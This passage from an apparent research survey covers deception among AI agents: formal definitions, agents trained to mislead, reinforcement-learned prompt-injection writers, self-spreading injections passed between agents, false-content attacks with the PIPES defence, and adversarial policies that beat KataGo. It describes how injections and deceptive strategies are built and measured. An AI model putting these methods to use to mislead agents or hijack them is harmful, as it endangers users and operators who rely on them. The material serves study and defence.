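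Chelărescu counts this as deception because it leads the others to adopt policies against their own interest. If deception requires a false belief, it is closer to bribery. The example is hypothetical, and Chelărescu describes this kind of deception as largely unexplored. One of the reviewed studies found that giving worked best when the amount given was deducted from the giver's own reward. Under that rule, the scheme would also substantially reduce the deceiver's reward.

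### Requiring intent

In 2023, Ward and colleagues formally defined deception as intentional, using causal games, which are diagrams of how agents' decisions affect each other and their payoffs. Under their definition, one agent deceives another about a statement if it intentionally causes the other to believe the statement, the statement is false, and the deceiver does not believe it. They count an agent as believing a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true.

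The account defines intention by an agent's reasons. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have been willing to act differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) develops this idea and identifies intended outcomes as those that give the agent a reason to choose its policy. For example, suppose calling takes effort. A caller that wanted only to make the listener believe there was food in the far corner would keep quiet if the listener already believed it.

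The definition excludes the falling robot, even if the robot intends its opponent to fall, because it does not cause the fall by changing what the opponent believes. It also excludes a caller that wrongly thinks there is food. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) similarly requires a deceiver to know the facts while misleading someone else about them, and advises caution in using the word "deception" where experiments can't establish both.

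The strongest reason to ask about intent is that intent helps predict what an agent will do next. If an animal gives false calls out of habit, we can stop the deception by blocking the calls, but if it calls because it wants the listener to be somewhere else, it may look for another way to mislead the listener.

Intent is harder to establish in a trained agent. Training may have favoured false calls because they drew listeners away, but once the policy is frozen, the agent may keep making them when no listener can hear. The reason for the calls then lies in the training rather than in anything the agent computes when it acts. Shkolnikov's test for a language model is whether its preference for a false answer changes with the advantage it could gain by misleading the recipient.

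Even a model that passes this test may not have invented the strategy. Shkolnikov compares such a model to a person who reads out a misleading script when told to. That person misleads the listener, but the deceptive plan came from whoever wrote the script.

### Training an agent to change beliefs

In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) rewarded agents directly for misleading others. In their game, Rescue the General, four blue soldiers have to drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier has to find the general and shoot him, and one green soldier collects wood. Only the red soldier can see which team each soldier in view belongs to. Blue soldiers can't even see who their own teammates are. The soldiers can't send messages, so they have to judge each other by how they move and shoot.

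The red soldier earned a bonus for actions that would make an observer less likely to think it was red. Let $\pi_z(a \mid h)$ be the probability that a soldier of team $z$ would take action $a$, and $P(z)$ the probability that the observer currently gives to team $z$. An observer who updates by Bayes' rule multiplies its probability that the soldier is red by

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{red}}(a \mid h)}{\sum_z \pi_z(a \mid h)\,P(z)},$$

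and the bonus is $-\log \rho$.

For example, a blue soldier meets a stranger, who could be any of the other five soldiers. The blue soldier assigns a probability of 0.2 to red, 0.2 to green and 0.6 to blue. Suppose a red soldier in this situation would walk towards a nearby tree 10% of the time, a green one 50% and a blue one 15%. If the stranger walks towards the tree, $\rho = 0.10/0.21 = 0.48$. The blue soldier's probability of red falls from 0.2 to about 0.1, and a red stranger earns a bonus of 0.74. If the stranger instead fires a shot that a red soldier would fire 50% of the time, a green one 5% and a blue one 10%, the probability of red rises to 0.59 and a red stranger's bonus is −1.08.

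In this formula, $h$ is the red soldier's estimate of what the observer thinks the red soldier has seen, rather than what it has actually seen. Shooting towards the general gives the red soldier away only if the observer thinks the soldier knows where the general is. Each agent learned to make these estimates with access to the other agents' predictions during training, and no longer needed those predictions afterward.

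Aitchison and colleagues trained four groups with the bonus and four without it. By the end of training, blue soldiers assigned an average probability of 0.617 to each player's true team when the red soldier had trained with the bonus, and 0.707 when it had not. A blue soldier that knew only its own team and the team sizes would have assigned 0.659. The researchers conclude that the deceptive soldier left the others worse informed than if they had observed nothing, but the 95% confidence intervals for both results include 0.659.

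The red soldier's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, on a scale where losing scores −10 and winning scores 10. The gain may have been small partly because the blue soldiers' predictions came from a separate network that did not choose their actions. The red soldier could therefore earn its bonus by confusing this network without changing what the blue soldiers did.

Red soldiers trained without the bonus did not learn to hide their team. The green soldier learned to hide its team even though it never received a bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red soldiers were pretending to be green, which made blue soldiers hostile to anyone who looked green. They also cite an earlier experiment in which teams of robots competing for food evolved deceptive signals without a bonus for deception.

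### Steering with accurate information

A steering agent can also change another agent's action without causing a false belief. The standard example comes from *Bayesian persuasion*, the economic theory behind the job recommender in the section on messages. A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, so without further evidence the judge acquits everyone. If an investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants.

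The prosecutor can do better by committing in advance to a less precise test and reporting every result honestly. Out of 100 defendants, the test is positive for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A defendant who tests positive is therefore 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge convicts all 60 who test positive.

No test could do better. The judge's probabilities of guilt must average 30% over all defendants, so the judge can assign a probability of 50% or more to at most $0.3/0.5 = 60\%$ of them.

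The judge knows how the test works and draws the right conclusion from it. Half of the defendants who test positive are guilty. The judge's verdicts are right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as without the test. The prosecutor raises the conviction rate from 0% to 60% with honest reports, so inducing an action does not require deception.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless mention Bayesian persuasion as a form of deception, because the sender discloses information selectively to influence the receiver. This description fits a recommender who knows which applicants are weak, but not the prosecutor in this example, who knows only what the test has shown. The prosecutor and the judge have the same beliefs about each defendant, so the example does not meet Chen and colleagues' condition that the receiver's belief differs from the sender's.

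The prosecutor can influence the judge because the prosecutor is committed to reporting the test result truthfully. A prosecutor who could run the test in private and report anything would always report a positive result, and the judge would have as little reason to listen as the employer whose recommender endorsed everyone.

In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) had language models play the sender and receiver in this and two similar problems. They searched for better prompts, for example by changing the tone of the sender's message, and did not retrain the models. In each round, a language model proposed a new prompt for each side that would do well against the other side's current mix of prompts. They represented commitment by showing the receiver the parts of the sender's prompt that shaped its messages.

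They changed the courtroom example so that the prosecutor chooses which existing evidence to present instead of designing a test. This makes the task more like the selective report. They measure how often the prosecutor describes an innocent defendant as guilty and call this the probability of lying. In the original problem, the best value for this number is three in seven, or 43%, but there it is the false-positive rate of an honestly reported test.

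The models learned strategies close to the theoretical optimum when the researchers reduced each message to a simple verdict, and did slightly worse with free text. Removing the receiver's information about the sender's strategy had little effect on how often the sender lied, which is surprising given how much the theory depends on commitment. Li and colleagues suggest that a sender may behave as if committed to protect its reputation. Another possible explanation is that the receiver made little use of the information.

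When the same two models played several rounds and the receiver could remember earlier ones, the sender's strategy changed back and forth during training. It was mostly honest at first, then lied more because lying benefited it, until too much lying led the receiver to retaliate. By the end, it lied relatively rarely. Li and colleagues compare this to bargaining, since a receiver that ignores all messages can leave both sides worse off.

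### Why a deeper model of others helps a deceiver

The judge avoided false beliefs because they understood how the prosecutor had chosen the test. Alon and colleagues study targets that can't understand the other agent in this way. They rank agents by *depth of mentalising*, the number of layers of other agents' reasoning that an agent can model. An agent at depth −1 does not model others at all. An agent at depth 0 assumes that others are at depth −1, an agent at depth 1 assumes that they are at depth 0, and so on.

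A shallow agent can't simply add a model of a deeper one. The deeper agent's reasoning includes a model of the shallow agent, so the shallow agent would have to model itself modelling the deeper agent, and so on without end.

Alon and colleagues show how a deeper agent can exploit this in a repeated *ultimatum game*. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if not, both get nothing. The receiver, at depth 0, considers two kinds of sender:

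- A *threshold* sender starts with a low offer and raises it after a rejection, up to a limit. The receiver's best policy is to reject low offers until they improve.
- A *random* sender picks each offer by chance. Rejecting an offer does not affect the next one, so the receiver should accept whatever it gets.

A sender at depth 1 can predict how the receiver will interpret its offers. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would almost never make, so the receiver concludes that it is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting. A random sender is equally likely to make any particular sequence of 12 offers, so the receiver does not treat a long run of low offers as evidence that the sender isn't random. Depending on its threshold, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

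This is deception even by the strict definition, although the sender makes no statements. The sender chooses its first offer by calculating what the receiver will believe and how the receiver will act on that belief.

### Noticing that something is wrong

The receiver can't work out what such a sender is doing, but it can notice that none of its theories fits. Alon and colleagues build this into an agent they call the ℵ-IPOMDP. (An IPOMDP, or interactive partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent that reasons about other agents' beliefs.) For each kind of sender it knows, the receiver simulates many games and makes two checks:

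1. It compresses the sequence of offers with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, and compares the result with the simulated games. A long run of equal offers compresses much better than a typical random sequence, although both are equally likely.
2. It checks whether its total earnings fall within the range it would expect from that kind of sender.

If a kind of sender fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once the receiver has ruled out every kind it knows, it concludes that it is facing a sender it can't model and rejects all further offers. This costs the receiver money too, but a sender that can predict this response has a reason not to trigger it.

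The sender in the experiment knew about both checks. It still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers more and pay enough to keep the receiver's earnings in the expected range. The ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

With strict settings, the checks led the receiver to mistake a truly random sender for a deceiver and end a game it would have profited from. Against deceptive senders, some settings cut the receiver's earnings by more than half. No setting worked best against every sender. The earnings check can also react to unexpected generosity, unless the designer sets it to detect only losses.

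The second test was a zero-sum game in which chance picks one of two payoff tables and only the row player knows which. The numbers below are the row player's winnings, which the column player pays. Neither player sees the payoffs until the end.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

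A row player at depth −1 assumes that the column player chooses at random. It therefore plays the row with the higher average payoff, which is the top row in table 1 (2 versus 0.67) and the bottom row in table 2. A column player at depth 0 works out which table is in play from the row player's moves and picks the column where it loses nothing.

In table 1, a row player at depth 1 can bluff by playing the bottom row. The column player concludes they are in table 2 and picks the left column, so the row player wins 4. The average gap between the two players' rewards was 7, close to the 8 that a perfect bluff would produce. But a column player at depth 2 recognizes the bluff and picks the right column, so the row player loses 2. The row player can't explain the column player's choices and attributes them to chance.

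Here Alon and colleagues gave the new checks to the bluffer. Since the payoffs were hidden, the bluffer could only check whether the column player's moves were typical. When they were not, it switched to the row with the best worst-case result, which an honest player would also choose. This left the column player with no bluff to exploit, and both players earned 0. In this game, the checks protected the bluffer from an opponent that reasoned more deeply, by making the bluffer play honestly.

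## Can language-model agents be steered in the same way?

Many language models now work as agents. A program sends the model a request, and the model replies with text or a *tool call*, such as a command to send an email or make a payment. The program carries out the call and sends back the result. The model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so it too has a fixed policy, $\pi_2(a \mid c, x)$, where $a$ is the model's next output, $x$ is the text in its input that an outsider wrote, and $c$ is the rest of the input, including the operator's instructions and the user's request.

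An outsider who wants the model to take a chosen action $a^*$ looks for the text $x$ that makes $\pi_2(a^* \mid c, x)$ as large as possible. This is the same problem as editing a camera image, but with a different limit. The image adversary could change every pixel value slightly, while the outsider can write anything but controls only part of the input. Gleave and colleagues objected that an attacker usually can't edit another agent's observations directly. That objection mostly doesn't apply here, because anyone can email a person whose assistant reads email.

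A robot learns its goal in training and receives its opponent's position in a known part of its input. A language model receives both its instructions and its data, which may come from anyone, as one sequence of words. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes two ways developers try to keep them distinct. Some use formats that separate instructions from data, and others train models to prioritize instructions from privileged sources.

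A language model can also use the meaning of a text to infer who probably wrote it. For example, it can detect that a request for a password is out of place in an email about a gym appointment. The runner in You Shall Not Pass could not infer why its opponent was lying on the ground.

### Learning to write an injection

The closest parallel to the attacks on game-playing agents is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write injections. They describe the writing as a Markov decision process in which the state is the attacker's goal, the user's task and the text so far, and each action adds a word or part of a word. The reward comes only after the target model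 has read the finished text. The attacker needs to see whether the target did what the attacker wanted, but doesn't need access to the target's weights.

They tested the method on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do jobs such as handling bank payments and email, and some of what they read contains injected instructions. An attack succeeds only if the agent makes a particular tool call with the right details, so confusing the agent is not enough.

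Success is rare at first, which makes learning hard. The training algorithm samples a group of texts and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so the attacker learns nothing from a group in which every text fails. Chen and colleagues allowed 260 attempts for each combination of user task and attacker's goal. If one text in 1,000 worked, the attacker would have only a 23% chance of at least one success in that many attempts. To let the attacker improve before its first success, they had another language model estimate whether each new text was more likely to work than the best one so far, and added this estimate to the reward.

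Each injection began with a plain instruction, and the trained model wrote only the ending. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Target model | Plain instruction alone | Best hand-written attack | Plain instruction with learned ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.5% | 23.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 4.0% | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behind an extra filter | 1.2% | 5.7% | 12.6% |
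| Meta-SecAlign-70B, trained to resist injection | 0% | 3.1% | 21.9% |

Part of the difference comes from the number of attempts, since the hand-written attacks did not get 260 tries at each case. On the banking tasks, Chen and colleagues tested the small model with the same number of attempts but no training and no comparison score. It succeeded in 17% of cases against GPT-5-nano, compared with 37% for the full method. GPT-4.1-nano was an easier target that required hardly any learning. Even without training or the score, the small model succeeded in 91% of cases against it, compared with 98% for the full method. All of these targets are well behind the best models of late 2026.

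The user might not notice anything wrong. GPT-5-nano completed 80% of its users' tasks without an attack and 90% under attack. The attacker's reward included a bonus for completing the user's task, but the learned endings may not have made the agent any better at those tasks. The method kept the best of many attempts, which favours runs where the agent happened to do well.

OpenAI has trained similar attackers on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to find attacks on its browser agent. According to OpenAI, a later attacker, GPT-Red, learned by self-play against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. It succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*.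 In one test, it got the agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office to change prices and cancel other customers' orders.

### Text that passes from agent to agent

An injection can also make an agent pass the injection on. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, an earlier system, Morris II, showed that such text can spread through applications built on language models, and another, Prompt Infection, showed that it can spread directly from model to model.

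Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied texts that spread through ordinary conversation. They searched for such texts with a simple form of evolution, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the candidates that had spread best. In their main test of spread over many steps, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages, and then lost all memory of the conversation, so a text could survive only if the receiving agent saved it in its own files.

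Some of the texts told agents to do something harmful or annoying, such as deleting a user's files. An agent counted as infected if it did this and also saved directions for passing the text on. The first carrier infected 61% of the agents it met. Later carriers infected 55% if they had saved the text in a file that the program loads into their standing instructions, and 17% if they had saved it elsewhere. Carriers that had saved it elsewhere usually didn't mention it. Since 88% of infected agents used the first kind of file, a carrier infected about half of the agents it met on average. A text like this would keep spreading if each carrier met more than two new agents.

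The researchers also tried texts that promoted a belief. When agents restated a belief in their own words, it often faded or changed while the text kept spreading. In one case, a message about American dominance turned into one about the importance of the computer systems the agents ran on. Texts that survived many steps tended to include directions to copy them exactly.

Whether agents accepted a text depended partly on what it said and who seemed to have sent it. In a simulated team of programmers, a text promoting love of whales spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, but one promoting the supremacy of AI did not. Agents were much less likely to accept a text when the researchers told them they were on a social network. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' standing instructions made them almost immune, even to texts evolved against that warning. Some warned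 agents even persuaded a carrier to remove the text from its files.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a simulated social network in which agents read each other's posts. They searched for text that would spread there by itself but found none, probably because unrelated posts diluted the message and agents were more suspicious. On Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, they found several attempts to spread such texts but no evidence that any had been very successful.

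OpenAI used reinforcement learning to find prompt injections that copy themselves. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a report in the Chinese trade press, OpenAI gave attackers like GPT-Red the extra objective of making the target repeat the injection where others could read it. One such attacker, built on GPT-5.4-mini, found injections that copied themselves through email and files when the target was built on the same model. A separate attack using workplace messages worked on GPT-5.5. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that all of this happened in simulations and that OpenAI saw no effects outside them.

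### False content without a command

An attacker can steer an agent without giving it any instructions. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to order noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. An honest restaurant is rated 4.5 and the attacker's is rated 3.9. The delivery platform sets the ratings, but each restaurant writes its own descriptive tags. The attacker writes a tag claiming that the platform has raised the restaurant's rating to 4.9, and the agent orders from the attacker.

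Kariyappa and colleagues call this a *state-corruption attack* because it gives the agent false information about its environment. If that information were true, the order would be exactly what the user asked for, so a second model that checks the agent's actions is likely to approve it. The false rating works like the false food call in the previous section.

Their defence, PIPES, checks the result of each tool call before the agent sees it. It divides the result into parts, such as the fields of a restaurant listing or the separate emails in an inbox, and a language model asks two questions about each part:

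1. Is this the kind of information that belongs here? A tag may describe a restaurant's food, but it should not announce a platform rating.
2. Does it contradict or override a more trusted source? The platform's own rating outranks anything the restaurant writes.

For listings with fixed fields, the designers write down in advance who controls each field and what it should contain. Emails and web pages can be about anything, so PIPES also uses the agent's reason for opening them. If the agent is looking for a login code from GitHub, PIPES checks whether each part is a login code and whether it came from GitHub. In the experiments, it removed any part that failed either check. PIPES gives the agent a way to tell who sent a signal, which Cope and McBurney's listeners lacked.

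Kariyappa and colleagues tested PIPES on 195 attack cases from six groups of tasks, including food delivery, travel booking and programming. In each case, the attacker could rewrite one part of one tool result. It had ten attempts and, after each failure, could read the reasoning of both the agent and the defence. The figures below are averages over the six groups.

| Agent | Attacks that succeed, no defence | Attacks that succeed, with PIPES | Usefulness without attack, no defence | Usefulness without attack, with PIPES |
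|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.7% | 2.3% | 90.6% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.6% | 1.1% | 84.0% | 86.5% |

With Gemma as the agent, a model that reviewed each action before the agent took it let through an average of 39% of attacks in the three groups of delivery, in-store and travel tasks, and 3% in the other three groups. PIPES let through 3% in the first three groups and 2% in the others. The reviewer may have missed more attacks in the first three groups because ordering from the wrong restaurant looks much like ordering from the right one.

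These rates combine attacks that used false facts with attacks that used commands, so they don't show how often false facts alone would succeed. The attacker was also Gemma 4 31B, with no special training. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning, or one with thousands of attempts, might find more gaps. PIPES checks whether a source is entitled to make a claim, but not whether the claim is true. A restaurant's lie about its own ingredients would pass unless a more trusted source contradicted it.

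### An injection from a trusted source

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four research teams compromised AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. By August, criminals were developing tools for injecting prompts through material that agents read, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

An incident in December involved a supplier rather than a criminal. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer made ordinary queries through the Chinese cloud provider's official tool and got back text addressed to the AI agent running them. The text requested details of the user's computer and the agent's own instructions. Alibaba Cloud said the text was a measure against suspected automated abuse and that it would stop returning such prompts. The developer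 did not supply the information, and there is no sign that any agent did.

The text came from the provider's real servers, with a valid security certificate, so a defence that checked only whether the source was genuine would have accepted it. Applying PIPES's first question might have caught it, because a request for the user's login name does not belong in the answer to a billing query.

### Training one model to prompt another

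The same kind of training can also help the target. Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026), in *RLPE*, trained a model with 9 billion parameters to write prompts for another model, gpt-oss-20b, whose weights did not change. The prompt writer sees ten questions that the other model has attempted, with its answers and whether they were right. It then writes one prompt $p$ for all future questions of that type, aiming to maximise

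$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_2(\cdot \mid p(q))}\big[R(q, y)\big],$$

where $p(q)$ is the prompt with question $q$ inserted, $y$ is the model's answer, and $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Singhal and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning algorithm as Chen and colleagues, and likewise needed only to query the target. The prompt writer earns its reward when the other model does its task well, whereas the attacker earned most of its reward when the target did something its user had not asked for.

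The table shows how often gpt-oss-20b answered correctly with prompts from different writers. The last column gives the better result from two leading mid-2026 models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, neither of which had this training.

| Test | Standard prompt | 9B writer before training | 9B writer after training | Leading model as writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata (puzzles) | 34.8% | 40.3% | 51.6% | 44.8% |
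| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning) | 15.3% | 19.7% | 27.5% | 23.0% |
| PlanBench (stacking blocks) | 5.2% | 22.3% | 46.6% | 58.1% |

The trained writer raised accuracy by 16.8, 12.2 and 41.4 points over the standard prompt. Some of this gain may come from getting the model to think for longer. The researchers ran gpt-oss-20b at its lowest reasoning setting and chose tests where more reasoning helps a lot. In one example, the learned prompt tells the model not to guess and to write out every step. Repeating the comparison at a high reasoning setting would show how much the prompts add beyond the effect of longer thinking.

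The writer's skill was also partly specific to the model it had trained with. On the puzzles, its prompts raised the accuracy of a larger model from the same family by 12.3 points, but GPT-5-nano's by only 1.2. They lowered the accuracy of three other models by 1.7 to 3.4 points, even though the writer had seen ten attempts by each model. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversaries likewise worked best against the kind of learner they had trained on.

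*How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) trains a small model to add tailored advice to each request, without changing the model that receives it. This guidance can be more precise, but the advisor has to run on every request.

### How far the comparison with game-playing agents goes

The similarity that the experiments support best is that an outsider can learn, from the target's behaviour alone, what input makes a fixed model take a chosen action. Physical interference can't explain these results, though it might explain some of those in the robot games. An agent paying a bill is also very unlikely to send money to a stranger unless something in its input leads it to.

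It is less clear why the learned texts work. Some injections may exploit quirks as senseless as the one that made the runner fall. Chen and colleagues found that their successful texts kept including one odd word with no apparent connection to the tasks. Endings containing it worked on up to 70 combinations of task and goal with Gemini-2.5-Flash. But Papadopoulos and colleagues' texts often kept spreading after agents reworded them, which suggests their meaning mattered more than their exact wording. Researchers could test any injection by paraphrasing it. If the paraphrase works equally well, the target is probably responding to the text's meaning.

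The warning against self-spreading ideas also has no counterpart in the robot games, where changing the runner's responses required retraining. An operator can change how a language model responds to a message by adding a paragraph to the model's input, without retraining it. The model's fixed policy determines how it responds to the whole input, and the attacker and the operator each write part of that input.

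The comparison is weakest on how steering begins. The robot adversaries learned to mislead their victims without being rewarded for it, whereas Chen and colleagues and OpenAI trained their models specifically to attack, and Papadopoulos and colleagues selected texts for their ability to spread. Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper learned to exploit another language model from its own payoff alone, but only in two-action games without conversation. These experiments don't show whether a language-model agent rewarded only for doing its own job would learn to write misleading messages to other agents, as Blumenkamp and Prorok's self-interested agent did.

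## Do greater skill and defensive training protect an agent?

The simulated runner that fell over when it saw an opponent on the floor was clumsy by human standards. A more skilled agent might not have such weaknesses, or might lose them by training against adversaries. Researchers have tested both ideas most thoroughly in Go, where the best programs play far better than any person.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

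In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board at the end.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches ahead from the most promising moves. The number of *visits* per move measures how much it searches. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

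The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training, it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the weights. KataGo's policy was fixed.

KataGo uses its own network to predict both players' moves when it searches, which makes sense in self-play. The adversary's search differs on the victim's turns:

1. On its own turns, the adversary follows moves that its own network suggests.
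2. On the victim's turns, it runs the victim's network and samples a reply.
3. When it reaches a new position, it estimates its chance of winning and updates its estimates for the moves that led there.

The adversary therefore looks for moves that work against KataGo's likely reply, even if a better reply would refute them. This applies the reduction from the first section by treating KataGo's policy as part of the environment. The reduction is only approximate here because the adversary predicts the network's first choice, while KataGo also searches. Simulating that search would multiply the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

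An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo and learn little. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it against an early, weaker version of KataGo, and moved on to stronger versions and more search as its win rate rose.

The first adversary received 0.13% as much training as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against it when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass when ending the game meant losing it. At that point, KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost every game.

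They trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it found a different weakness:

1. The adversary places a small group of stones that looks doomed.
2. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that join up into a ring.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo builds up a large lead elsewhere.
4. The adversary captures the whole ring and wins.

This *cyclic attack* won every game when KataGo played without search and 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It still won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, though each of these two figures comes from only 50 games. At ten million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo, or 10% by a later estimate.

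For much of the game, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves a beginner might find. Its estimated chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues also compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. The change barely affected the true state of the game, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

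The adversary is a poor Go player. A Go novice on the research team beat it, and it reached only a beginner's rank over more than 2,300 games on a public server. It was somewhat handicapped there because it predicted people's moves with KataGo's network, but the researchers doubt that a better model of people would have helped much. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and novices beat the adversary. This cycle is good evidence that the adversary wins by exploiting KataGo rather than by playing well. The blinding test from the robot games would not work here, because a player who can't see the opponent's stones can't play Go.

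People can use the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the same server, without computer help. He even won after giving the program nine free stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have used the attack against several other top programs. The adversary itself won only 6% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two of those programs, because it still chose moves by predicting KataGo's replies. Pelrine, however, could adapt the general idea to a new opponent.

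More search gave KataGo some protection. Of ten positions where it had chosen a losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight with 500,000. But the adversary had learned to set deeper traps for opponents that search more. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

### Why self-play leaves gaps

Self-play may not remove such weaknesses, even though each version of the agent has to beat an opponent that has learned its habits. In theory, some forms of self-play reach a Nash equilibrium if the learner eventually finds a best response. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, give several reasons why this may not happen.

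Training can go round in circles. Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by playing against its latest copy. If the copy plays rock, the agent learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version always beats the one before it and always loses to the one after. Averaged over all the versions, the agent plays each move a third of the time, which is the equilibrium, but no single version plays that way. The same kind of cycle occurs in Go, where the adversary beats KataGo, the novice beats the adversary, and KataGo beats the novice, although some researchers expected cycles to matter less among strong players of such games.

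An agent can also get stuck at a policy that no small change would improve, or its network may be unable to represent the best policy.

Self-play also teaches an agent mainly about positions that its own play produces. Suppose KataGo loses one self-play game in 100,000 because it misjudges a particular position. Correcting the mistake would raise its win rate in self-play by at most 0.001 percentage points, so self-play provides almost no training signal for correcting it. But an adversary that can bring about the position in every game could win every game.

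KataGo's later training supports this explanation. Large rings are normally very rare. Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08% of self-play games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that used just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

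### Three defences in Go

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether stronger defences would hold against newly trained adversaries. They chose Go partly because it should be an easy case for defence. An adversary has few legal moves at each turn, the programs are far better than people, and perfect play would be both strong and safe.

The first defence was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had continued for another year. The second was nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.

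The third defence was a different kind of network. KataGo uses a *convolutional* network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

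The table shows the new adversaries' results. The last column compares the computation used to train each adversary, and any earlier adversary it started from, with that used to train the victim.

| Defended program | Attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
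| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, last adversary in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

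In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its input marks the moves the rule forbids.

After nine rounds of defensive training, KataGo could beat every earlier adversary but not the last one. The new attacks mostly used rings of a different size or shape, or with different stones inside. People find these variations subtle and no harder to defend against. KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning a general rule.

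The nine rounds did make KataGo harder to exploit. The separately trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But the defence required a lot of computation, because finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. It also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. The defended version lost 66% of its games against the version it started from when both used 4,096 visits. Wu had put far fewer ring positions into KataGo's main training to protect its normal strength.

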